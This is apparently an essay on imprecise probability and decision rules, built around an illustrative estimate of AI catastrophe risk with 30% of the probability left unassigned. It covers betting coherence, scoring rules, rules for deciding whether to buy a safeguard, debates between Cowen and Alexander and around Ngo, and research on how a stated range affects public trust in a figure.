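| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Each bet is favorable at some probabilities in your range and unfavorable at others, so it seems reasonable to turn down A and then to turn down B. You end up with nothing, when taking both would have earned you $5 for certain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would turn down both.

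If H were AI catastrophe, the illustrative speaker would accept bet A, because its expected gain is positive throughout their range of 25% to 55%. But at other stakes, they would miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers to buy a ticket from them for $45 that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs, then offers to sell them an identical ticket for $35. The speaker sells only for $55 or more and buys only for $25 or less, so they refuse both offers. Accepting both would have earned them $10 whether or not catastrophe occurred.

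Elga argues that every way of avoiding this result has a serious flaw. The speaker could bet according to the midpoint of their range, but it would be strange for evidence that can't fix a probability to fix an exact price for a bet. (In the illustrative estimate, the midpoints for takeover, misuse and fine are 30%, 25% and 60%, which total 115%.) They could instead narrow their range after each choice, so that turning down bet A commits them to probabilities of at least 60%. But then putting on a raincoat would have to make someone more confident of rain.

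When they refuse A, they could also plan to accept B, and stick to that plan. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences as if she had never been offered A. He doesn't see how she could be rationally required to accept B after refusing A, but free to refuse B if A was never offered.

#### Replies

Some philosophers accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi had already defended this consequence of his own theory, and Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his main premise. He asks readers to imagine someone turning down both bets and consider whether that seems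 rational.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and, separately, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich reply that some ways of choosing with imprecise probabilities do forbid refusing both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point for the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected gain. Someone who follows it can reason as follows:

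1. If I take A, I will then take B, because having both guarantees me $5 while A alone could have a negative expected gain.
2. If I refuse A, I will then refuse B, because B alone could have a negative expected gain too.
3. Taking A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so I should take A.

The rule has a cost of its own, since it sometimes requires people to pay to *avoid* relevant information.

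Even if no rule for acting on probability ranges were satisfactory, that might not count against having them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares imprecise opinions with goods that nobody can rank, such as two very different careers. Both lead to trouble over a series of choices. Someone might swap one career for another they can't rank against it, then swap that for a slightly worse version of the first. Few people conclude from this that all careers must have an exact ranking.

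This last reply seems the strongest. Elga's bets reveal a problem with coordinating choices over time, but they provide no evidence about H, so they can't show that 45% is a better opinion than a range from 10% to 80%. Someone with a range can also see, without settling on a single credence, that taking both bets beats taking neither at every probability in the range. They only need to remember this when the second offer arrives.

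### A probability for each probability

Another way to express ignorance is to spread probability over the possible probabilities. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe somewhere between 25% and 55% could treat every figure in that range as equally credible. Their overall probability is then the average, 40%.

For a single bet, only this average matters. The person will pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if it wins, just as someone certain the probability is 40% would. If they treat every possible mixture in Ellsberg's urn as equally likely, their average for blue is 1/3, so they have no reason to prefer red.

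The spread matters for repeated events and for learning. If all biases of the unknown coin are equally likely, the chance of two heads in a row is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for the fair coin. The spread also explains why one toss changes your credence much more for the unknown coin. An orthodox Bayesian can therefore say that this method already expresses ignorance, and that an unassigned share adds only a reluctance to bet.

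That is a good answer for someone who can say how credible each figure in the spread is. They then have an ordinary forecast of 40%, and nothing is left unassigned. But if a person who says they have no grounds for choosing between 25% and 55% can't do this, they have the same problem assigning credibility as they had choosing a figure. A person could also use the spread as a reason to avoid uncertain bets, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this departs from the orthodox theory as much as using ranges does.

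### Grading a forecast with an unassigned share

Forecasters can measure their accuracy by their squared errors, as in the Brier score. De Finetti used this score in a second test of whether credences are coherent, which Schervish and colleagues describe alongside the betting test. A set of forecasts fails if some other set would score better whatever happened.

The three named figures in the illustrative estimate fail this test. Adding up the squared errors for takeover, misuse and fine gives the following totals, where lower is better:

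| What happens | Forecast of 15%, 10%, 45% | Forecast of 25%, 20%, 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.935 | 0.905 |
| Misuse | 1.035 | 1.005 |
| Fine | 0.335 | 0.305 |

Dividing the unassigned 30% equally among the three outcomes improves the score by 0.03, whichever outcome occurs. The speaker can object that 15%, 10% and 45% are lower limits, so it is unfair to grade them as forecasts. A fair grader would have to score the whole range.

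A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person gets the best expected score only by reporting their real opinion. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property for single probabilities. Someone at 40% expects a score of 0.24 for reporting 40%, and 0.25 for reporting 50%. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper rule exists for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability, if the score is a single real number that changes continuously with the forecast.

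For example, suppose a grader scores single credences with the Brier score and has to choose two penalties for the range "25% to 55%", one if there is a catastrophe and one if there isn't.

| Penalties for the range | A precise forecast to compare | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.20 | 40% gets 0.36 and 0.16 | The range does worse either way, so nobody should report it |
| 0.30 and 0.20 | 45% gets 0.3025 and 0.2025 | The range does better either way, so someone whose credence is 45% should report the range |
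| 0.36 and 0.16 | 40% gets 0.36 and 0.16 | The scores are the same, so there is no reason to report the range instead of 40% |

As a precise forecast moves from 0% to 100%, its two penalties trace an unbroken curve. Any penalties for the range must put it on the worse side of the curve, on the better side or on the curve itself, and each position causes one of these problems. A grader could avoid them by giving separate marks for accuracy and narrowness, but then couldn't always tell which of two forecasters had done better.

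Probability ranges are hard to grade even across many forecasts. A grader could check whether events that a forecaster puts at 15% to 45% happen between 15% and 45% of the time, but someone who answers "0% to 100%" to every question would always pass. The grader therefore also has to reward narrow ranges, and decide how to weigh narrowness against accuracy.

#### Ways around the theorem

Schervish and colleagues show that a questioner can still discover a person's whole set of probabilities with an ordinary strictly proper score, by asking which single forecasts the person would be willing to submit. The answer depends on how the person chooses. If they accept any forecast that is best under at least one probability in their set, the forecasts they accept are exactly that set.

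If they choose by the worst case instead, they submit only one number. Under the Brier score, it is the number in their range closest to 50%, so the illustrative speaker would submit 50% for catastrophe and 45% for takeover. Under another strictly proper score that Schervish and colleagues consider, it is the number closest to about 58%, so the same speaker would submit 55% for catastrophe.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that forecasters can't resolve such indecision on their own without removing the uncertainty behind it. Whoever will use the forecast has to share their preferences with the forecasters. That could work when a government commissions a forecast, but not when someone publishes an estimate for anyone to read.

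In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that Joyce can't hold both of his views, that credences are rational because of how close they are to the truth and that they should sometimes be imprecise. Someone who thinks credences should also reflect the weight of the evidence, even if that makes them less accurate, can accept the theorem and still leave a share unassigned.

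The practical problem is harder to avoid. Without a proper score, readers can't easily tell a forecaster who doesn't know from one who is avoiding commitment. Forecasters could still base the unassigned share on a record of successful predictions, as Ngo suggests, but only because those predictions can be ordinary ones, which can be scored.

### Where the 30% comes from

These arguments help explain how anyone can put a precise figure on what they don't know. The unassigned share makes no sense as the probability of having no probability, because whether the speaker has a probability for catastrophe is a fact about the speaker, not an outcome like takeover or misuse. It also can't be the probability that none of the listed outcomes happens, because that is zero if the list is complete.

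The unassigned 30% makes sense as a measure of missing evidence. The philosopher Franz Huber subtracts the support for a claim and the support for its denial from the total, and treats what remains as the degree to which the evidence supports neither. The speaker gets the 30% by the same kind of subtraction, so the figures add up to 100%. Similarly, someone with receipts for 70% of last month's spending can say that 30% is unaccounted for without treating "unaccounted for" as another thing they bought. To justify a share of 30% rather than 20%, the speaker has to explain why the evidence supports takeover only to 15%, misuse only to 10% and fine only to 45%.

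The unassigned 30% also makes sense as the width of a range, since the probability of catastrophe runs from 25% to 55%. The two readings give the same number here but need different defenses, because someone with plentiful but contradictory evidence could have a range 30 points wide with very little evidence missing.

Both readings face the objection that the range's endpoints are too precise. A speaker who left 30% unassigned because they couldn't defend one exact number now has to defend two, and explain why the range runs from 25% to 55% rather than from 24% to 57%. Elga's complaint about the midpoint rule also applies here. If we should doubt that the evidence fixes a ticket's value at exactly $45, we should equally doubt that it fixes the highest buying price at exactly $25.

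A range of ranges only creates more edges. Lyon (2017) instead models credence as vague and adds a best guess to the usual range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, more practically, that people should make their model of belief only as complicated as they need. Calculations of a cannonball's path can ignore the moon, while predictions of the tides need to include the moon but not Venus. On this view, a range with approximate edges is still worth using when one number would hide something important.

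That seems right, though it means giving up the claim that a range removes all arbitrariness. A range does make the arbitrariness matter less. If a person's single credence should have been 41% instead of 40%, then at a price of $40.50 they sell a ticket they should have bought. If the bottom of their range should have been 26% instead of 25%, then at $25.50 they turn down a ticket they should have bought, but they never take the wrong side of the bet.

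## How can a decision be made when part of the probability is unassigned?

Someone who doesn't know what a bet on AI catastrophe is worth can refuse it, but a government considering a safeguard can't avoid deciding, because going without the safeguard is also a choice.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, in units that include everything people care about. A safeguard costs 20 and halves the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is *p* without the safeguard, the expected results are −100*p* without it and −20 − 50*p* with it. These are equal at 40%, so the safeguard is worth buying only if the probability is higher than that. The illustrative speaker's range runs from 25% to 55%:

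| Probability of catastrophe | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −32.5 | −25 |
| 40% | −40 | −40 |
| 55% | −47.5 | −55 |

### What different rules recommend

| Rule | With the safeguard | Without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the range | −47.5 | −55 | Adopt |
| Best case in the range | −32.5 | −25 | Reject |
| Hurwicz's rule, equal weights | −40 | −40 | Tie |
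| Rescaling (35.7%) | −37.9 | −35.7 | Reject |
| Equal sharing over three outcomes (45%) | −42.5 | −45 | Adopt |
| Discarding only clearly worse options | −47.5 to −32.5 | −55 to −25 | Either |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the worst-case rule in 1989 and called it maxmin expected utility. A person finds each option's lowest expected result across the range of probabilities, then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares this to playing against an opponent who picks the probability that hurts them most.

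In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the worst and best cases for decisions made with very little evidence (*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, 2020). The worst case gets a weight α, the "pessimism index", and the best case gets 1 − α. In this example, this means acting on a probability of 25% + α × 30%, so anyone with α above one half buys the safeguard.

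Denœux reports an argument by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz that supports this rule. They assume, among other things, that dividing an outcome into two versions with identical payoffs shouldn't change anyone's choice. Their assumptions imply that, under complete ignorance, only the best and worst results of each option matter. This counts against equal sharing, which depends on how the list divides the outcomes, but it doesn't determine which α to use. One proposal treats α as the person's probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly for them. A speaker who can give that probability has a single credence in catastrophe and doesn't need a special rule.

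#### Regret

Another approach is to minimize regret, the difference between what a person gets and what the best choice would have given them. Suppose the safeguard has an even chance of stopping a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is coming, the expected result is −70 with the safeguard and −100 without it, so going without has a regret of 30. If none is coming, buying the safeguard has a regret of 20.

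Denœux describes a version of this rule by Ronald Yager that uses each option's largest possible regret for the unassigned share:

- With the safeguard: 0.45 × 20 + 0.30 × 20 = 15
- Without it: 0.25 × 30 + 0.30 × 30 = 16.5

The safeguard narrowly wins. But oddly, adding another option can reverse the order of the first two under this rule, as Denœux illustrates with stocks. Suppose the government could also speed up AI development, which would gain 10 if all went well and lose 150 in a catastrophe. This is worse than doing nothing at every probability of catastrophe from 25% to 55%, so the government should never choose it. Yet adding it raises the expected regret to 22.5 with the safeguard and 21 without it, so the government would now reject the safeguard.

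#### Rules that permit more than one choice

Under maximality, a person discards an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. Under E-admissibility, they keep an option only if it is best at at least one of those probabilities. Both rules permit the government to buy the safeguard or go without it. Troffaes notes that the two rules always agree when there are only two options.

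E-admissibility and maximality can give different answers when there are three options. Suppose a half-measure costs 11 and reduces the probability of catastrophe by a quarter. Its expected result is −11 − 75*p*. E-admissibility excludes it because it is not the best option at any probability. Maximality permits it because it beats the full safeguard at 25% and beats having no safeguard at 55%. Troffaes gives an argument for excluding such options. If the government tossed a fair coin to choose between the full safeguard and no safeguard, its expected result would be −10 − 75*p*, which is better than the half-measure by 1 at every probability.

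These rules permit more than one option when the speaker's opinion gives no reason to choose between them. If someone learns more and narrows their range, the number of permitted options never increases. The worst-case rule, by contrast, usually selects one option even under complete ignorance.

However, a permissive rule may allow almost anything. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that maximality is plausible under deep uncertainty but conflicts with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can. An action's indirect effects may be very important and almost impossible to predict, so few options are better than their rivals at every reasonable probability. A government in this position would have to choose on other grounds, such as which decision is easier to reverse.

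### When the unassigned share makes no difference

The rules disagree about the safeguard because its threshold of 40% lies inside the speaker's range. A different price can move the threshold outside it:

| Cost of the safeguard | Threshold | Results at 25%, with and without | Results at 55%, with and without | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | −22.5 and −25 | −37.5 and −55 | Adopt |
| 20 | 40% | −32.5 and −25 | −47.5 and −55 | Depends on the rule |
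| 30 | 60% | −42.5 and −25 | −57.5 and −55 | Reject |

All the rules above recommend the safeguard at a cost of 10, because it is better throughout the range, and none recommends it at a cost of 30. In either case, the government can decide without knowing how to divide the unassigned 30%. The division affects the decision only if the safeguard costs between 12.5 and 27.5.

(One even more permissive rule, interval dominance, discards an option only if its best expected result is below another option's worst. At a cost of 10 it still permits going without the safeguard, because −25 is higher than −37.5. This seems too permissive, since the safeguard is better at every probability in the range.)

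The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends much the same test to regulators and calls it breakeven analysis. In *‘We simply do not know’*, an article on regulation under Knightian uncertainty, he imagines a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should go ahead even if nobody can say how likely any figure in that range is.

When the threshold lies inside the range, a government might delay the decision and gather evidence. At a cost of 20, the wrong choice loses at most 7.5 in expectation, which is the difference between the options at either end of the range. Research that would settle the probability is therefore worth at most 7.5 for this decision, and waiting has its own drawbacks. One way to gather evidence is to write and price scenarios, as *Dark Speculation* proposes. Its model suggests that this could restrain excessive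 pessimism as well as complacency.

### How severity lowers the threshold

For a safeguard that costs *c* and removes a fraction *k* of the probability of a catastrophe costing *L*, the threshold is

*p* = *c* / (*k* × *L*).

The threshold is lower when the catastrophe is worse. If the catastrophe in the example cost more than 160 instead of 100, the threshold would fall below 25%, and the government should buy the safeguard even if the whole unassigned share belonged to "fine".

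The philosopher Huw Price argues for this principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already poses risks today. He argues that anyone who wants to set aside a potentially enormous disaster has to show that it is extremely unlikely, and that the editorial doesn't do this.

Institutions already adjust the burden of proof to how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

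Price suggests commercial aviation as a guide to how much AI risk people should accept. He puts the rate of serious accidents at about one in 10 million flights and treats it as a very rough upper limit on the risk from AI that threatens the whole species. But the right threshold also depends on the cost of the safeguard. If a safeguard halves the probability of catastrophe, a threshold of one in 10 million is right only when the loss from the catastrophe is 20 million times the cost of the safeguard. That may be true of a research program, but it is much less clear for a ban on advanced AI, which could deprive people of cures for diseases and other large benefits.

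Price considers the objection that a big enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything. He admits that the objection has force when the probability is tiny, but the probabilities people claim for AI are much larger, as is the illustrative speaker's lower limit of 25%. Price's argument is therefore a very strong reason to take AI catastrophe seriously, but a government still has to compare the costs and effects of particular safeguards.

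### Should people plan for the worst case?

Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule is less cautious than it sounds, because it assumes the worst *probability* in the range and then averages over the outcomes as usual. The safeguard only halves the probability of catastrophe, so the catastrophe could still happen with it in place. That outcome totals −120 (−20 for the safeguard and −100 for the catastrophe), compared with a worst outcome of −100 without the safeguard. Someone using maximin, an older rule that considers only the worst outcome, would therefore reject the safeguard, while someone using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would adopt it.

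#### Soares's objections

Nate Soares objects to this mixture of caution and ordinary gambling in *Knightian uncertainty* (2014). He imagines two boxes, each with two drawers, A and B. You don't know which box you have, and you must open one drawer. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. Drawer A loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, but in the worse box its rare prize is over $99,200, which makes the drawer worth more than $2 on average. Someone who follows the worst-case rule assumes they have the worse box, compares the averages and opens drawer A. They will almost certainly lose $1,000, although drawer B would have guaranteed them at least $2.

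Soares thinks caution belongs in the values people give to outcomes. He would turn down a bet that pays slightly more money on average if it carried a one in a thousand chance of losing $898, because losing that much would hurt him more than the extra money would help. But once the values include all such effects, he sees no reason to add more caution. On this view, a government that fears catastrophe more than the figure of 100 reflects should raise the figure rather than change its decision rule.

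His other main example is a tennis match that has already been played between two unequal players, but you don't know which was better. A trusted friend gives you a complicated logical sentence that is true only if Anabel won, but you haven't worked out whether it is true. If you conclude that your credence that Anabel won should be either 0% or 100%, and apply the worst-case rule, you will refuse to bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one in your favor.

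The tennis example is a good reason not to use the worst-case rule with a range from 0% to 100%, but it has little force against using the rule with a narrower range. The illustrative speaker, for example, would bet on catastrophe at any odds better than three to one. The drawers example is a more serious problem because it shows that the rule doesn't protect people from terrible results. Still, someone might use the rule because they can't defend any one probability in their range, not because they expect it to keep them safe. Soares answers that people have to act on their best credence, however rough, but defenders of imprecise probability dispute this.

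He does accept the worst-case rule as a useful habit for some people. Humans are often overconfident, and their real choices involve money and time rather than exact measures of value.

#### Sunstein's limited defense

Sunstein defends planning for the worst outcome, but only in some circumstances. He starts from a choice described by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice.

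Gardiner's example relies on three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls gave for using maximin: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this assumes people have probabilities, which they lack under pure Knightian uncertainty. He concedes that the objection can succeed when the probability has known limits, as it does in the illustrative estimate. He takes more seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare.

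A society that paid to eliminate each of a thousand possible catastrophes could also ruin itself, leaving nothing for dangers that were less extreme but much more likely. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is without protection, and how much people give up to protect themselves.

These questions don't settle the safeguard example, because buying the safeguard improves the result by 7.5 at the top of the range and worsens it by 7.5 at the bottom. If the catastrophe cost 150, the gain at the top would be 21.25 and the loss at the bottom only 1.25. The threshold would still be inside the range, at about 27%, but the answers to Sunstein's questions would clearly favor buying the safeguard. Asking these questions is more useful than applying a fixed rule, though it requires people to compare the size of gains and losses even when they can't say how likely each is.

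### Does ignorance mean that things will be fine?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the results of a technology as radical as AI. He points out that no one at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel eras had much idea what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one where AI destroys humanity. He concludes that people should go ahead with AI, though he also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

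The writer Scott Alexander accuses him of the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander can't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tries several interpretations:

- **Inventions have never destroyed humanity, so AI probably won't.** Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which would suggest a probability near 100%. Someone has to explain why one comparison is better than the other.
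- **Extinction is only one of many possibilities.** If a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, people could invent a hundred stories about it, with aliens who wanted to convert us or buy uranium. This wouldn't reduce the chance of an attack to 1%.
- **Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, so people should assume it is safe.** Early in the COVID pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread.

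These replies refute the view that ignorance is evidence of safety. In the illustrative estimate, "fine" could be as low as 45%, so the speaker can't say that a good outcome is more likely than not.

Alexander's own alternative is weaker because its result depends on how the outcomes are listed. He gives a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, based on his own thinking, but says that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. That rule divides the probability equally between two outcomes. Dividing it equally among takeover, misuse and fine would put catastrophe at 67%. Alexander objects to counting scenarios when the result is 1%, and the same objection applies here.

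Cowen also has an argument that doesn't depend on the fallacy. He thinks the long period of stability that most Americans have known is ending anyway, so people can't choose to keep things as they are. Slowing AI could mean giving up its benefits, including help with other existential risks, and letting China take the lead, so the loss a safeguard causes is uncertain too. If that loss could be anywhere from 10 to 40, the worst case with the safeguard is −40 − 27.5 = −67.5, compared with −55 without it. Under the worst-case rule, the government would then reject the safeguard.

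This is a good reason to examine the costs of slowing down, but it doesn't show that people should go ahead. Cowen expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, which is itself a long-range prediction. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, his prediction is as doubtful as a pessimistic one.

### Counting the whole unassigned share as doom

The opposite mistake is to argue that the chance of catastrophe is 55% because nobody can rule that out. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* argues that radical uncertainty should move optimists' and pessimists' estimates closer together.

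Someone who follows the worst-case rule can plan for 55% without believing it. But when they face several dangers at once, they have to be careful not to count the same unassigned share more than once.

Suppose a government has one agency for takeover and another for misuse. Each can buy a safeguard that costs 18 and halves the probability of its own kind of catastrophe, so under the worst-case rule each buys if that probability could be above 36%. Both agencies count the same unassigned 30% toward their own danger, which puts takeover as high as 45% and misuse as high as 40%, so both buy. The government's worst case is then −36 − 27.5 = −63.5, compared with −55 if it had bought neither safeguard. Buying only one would be worse still, at −65.5 or −68.

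## How should such an estimate be stated, and how do readers take it?

Two agencies can count the same unassigned 30% twice if each hears only the upper figure for its own danger. Readers of a published estimate can make similar mistakes, and its wording can make such errors more or less likely.

### Reporting a model or an adjusted figure

Ngo's suggestion of stating a separate Knightian share comes in an endnote to *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. In the post, he mainly argues that conversations about AI risk go wrong because people follow different norms without noticing. Under "inside view norms", a person reports what their own model implies, without allowing for flaws in it that they can't identify. Under "Knightian norms", they adjust the figure for such flaws first. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate would put the chance of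 cooperation near zero under inside view norms, but might say 10%, 20% or 30% under Knightian norms.

Ngo prefers to adjust, because the hardest part of thinking about the future is often knowing what to ask. Someone in 1823 who wondered which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 would probably never have thought of computer science.

Two people with exactly the same opinion can end up far apart. Suppose Anna and Ben both have a model that makes AI catastrophe 90% likely. Both think there is an even chance that the model is badly wrong, and both would put catastrophe at 10% if it were. Anna reports what her model implies, 90%. Ben reports

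0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

They would accept the same bets, but anyone listening would think they disagreed.

In Ngo's imagined conversation, one person announces a 90% risk and the other asks how anybody could be so sure about something unprecedented. They argue about whether such forecasts are possible, both get frustrated, and neither learns what the other thinks about AI. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky. He gives three pieces of advice:

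- Describe your model rather than the world. "I see very few ways for us to survive" starts a better conversation than "we're all going to die".
- If you do describe the world, choose words that would still be accurate with much more or much less Knightian uncertainty, such as "we're *probably* all going to die".
- If you give a number, say whether you have adjusted it, as in "90% doom on my inside view".

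The speaker in the example can follow the second piece of advice by checking whether a phrase holds across the whole range. "Takeover is less likely than not" is accurate however the 30% is divided, but "things will probably be fine" is not accurate for every division.

One commenter on the post objects that the disagreement is often about how to reason, so better wording won't remove it. On this view, Cowen objects to Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about AI and would object just as much if Yudkowsky said "at least 10%". Ngo accepts that there are deep philosophical differences but doubts that they matter much once people discuss AI in detail.

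Another commenter points out that doubt about a model doesn't always make a person more hopeful. They find it hard to predict when and how advanced AI will arrive, and this makes them more pessimistic because people will struggle to control something they can't predict. If Ben had thought catastrophe was 90% likely even if his model was wrong, he would have reported 90% too.

A third reader suggests that speakers say what would make their model fail, for example if running many AI researchers in parallel turned out to be expensive. Ngo replies that the central cases of Knightian uncertainty are less specific, because the concepts in the model may be useless. Another reader says that people who claim heavy Knightian uncertainty should give reasons that others can criticize, as people who predict doom do.

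That last demand seems fair, and it applies to anyone who leaves 30% unassigned. Ngo's most useful suggestion is to say whether a number is adjusted, because this takes only a few words and would have shown that Anna and Ben agree. He would rather people gave no credences at all on such subjects, but a government that will buy a safeguard if the risk reaches 40% can't tell from "very few ways to survive" whether to buy it.

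### One estimate in seven formats

| Format | The illustrative estimate | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One number | "My p(doom) is 25%" | Other ways of treating the 30% give 36%, 40%, 45% or 55% |
| Overlapping answers | Takeover at least 15%, catastrophe at least 25%, no takeover at least 55% | The answers overlap |
| Area chart | Areas of 15, 10, 45 and 30 squares | The last area isn't an outcome |
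| Distribution | A curve from 25% to 55% for catastrophe | The speaker has no opinion about the curve's shape |
| Range | Catastrophe 25% to 55% | How takeover and misuse compare |
| Two questions about evidence | 25% for catastrophe, 45% against | How takeover and misuse compare |
| Likelihood and confidence | "Unlikely" to "about as likely as not", with low confidence | The actual figures |

Christiano's 2023 list gives overlapping answers, a format that suits an audience whose members want to know different things. But the three figures in the table happen to add up to 95%, so a reader could easily mistake them for a complete breakdown with some rounding.

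An area chart prevents double counting because each square can have only one color. But thirty gray squares for the unassigned share look like a fourth possible outcome. Putting them between catastrophe and fine would help, with a label explaining that they could belong to either.

#### Distributions

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) argues for showing a whole distribution because "means are misleading". Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps toward catastrophe, adapted from an argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Multiplying their average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one picked at random for each step. About half gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

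A single low answer greatly reduces the result. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even 100% at the last step can't raise it. Bates compares relying on the average to ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because people have 1.97 legs on average.

The comparison is helpful for someone deciding what to research, since finding out whether the risk is tiny or enormous could be valuable, but it is misleading for someone deciding whether to bet. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 20%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which very small values pull down sharply. In this example, the geometric mean would be under 3%. If the simulations pick the six answers independently, the ordinary average of their results should stay at about 18.7%.

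The spread also comes from differences between respondents, so it doesn't measure how unsure any one of them was. Some told Bates that they couldn't answer accurately without giving their own distribution.

The speaker in the example couldn't draw such a curve, because they have no opinion about which figures between 25% and 55% are more likely. Lohn similarly objects that distributions impose a structure analysts can rarely justify.

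#### Two more questions

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The speaker in the example would answer 25% and 45%. Two claims like these are easier to argue about than a figure for ignorance.

Lohn admits that the answers might be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, because analysts have less practice giving them. He also expects great ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so lead to more aggressive policies. This could be a reason to worry about the format, because "catastrophe is 55% plausible" sounds like a prediction that catastrophe will probably happen, when it means only that 45% of the evidence counts against it.

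#### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has long had to report findings backed by very different amounts of evidence. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the panel's language, one of its scales expresses confidence, based on the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. Another expresses likelihood by putting probabilities into words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on such wording, lists "likely" as 66–100%, "very likely" as 90–100% and "virtually certain" as 99–100%. Likelihood roughly matches what Joyce calls the balance of evidence, and confidence roughly matches its weight.

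The illustrative range for catastrophe fits this system badly because it spans two terms, "unlikely" (up to 33%) and "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%). The panel might use neither, since it generally states a likelihood only where confidence is high, as *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* notes. An author who followed that practice would report low confidence and give no likelihood for AI catastrophe, whereas the illustrative speaker leaves only 30% of the probability unassigned.

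Two scales are also harder to use than one. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of the panel's special reports, mentions criticism that authors had applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. If climate scientists have this trouble even with official guidance, we can hardly expect someone reading about AI risk for the first time to do better.

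### Do readers trust a range less?

People may prefer to give one number because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Experiments suggest that giving a numerical range does little harm, but vaguely admitting uncertainty does more.

In four online experiments with 4,249 participants in all, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared several ways of expressing uncertainty. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, and a third read instead that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale were:

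| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The drop from 4.52 to 4.31 was too small to be statistically significant, though the four experiments together showed that a range slightly reduces trust in the number. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a figure of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but didn't reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

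Those numbers described the present, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this in May 2020 with 2,309 people in Britain. Some read an estimate of daily COVID deaths in the past week, and others read a forecast for the coming week. Adding a range, such as 371 to 1,081 around a forecast of 591, made no significant difference to trust. A sentence about unquantified uncertainty reduced trust in the number, but not in the people who produced it.

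In a larger study by the same team, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, giving a range lowered trust in a number by 0.15 points out of seven, and describing the uncertainty in a sentence lowered it by 0.26. So a speaker who says "30% unassigned" will probably lose less trust than one who says "of course, there's a lot we don't know".

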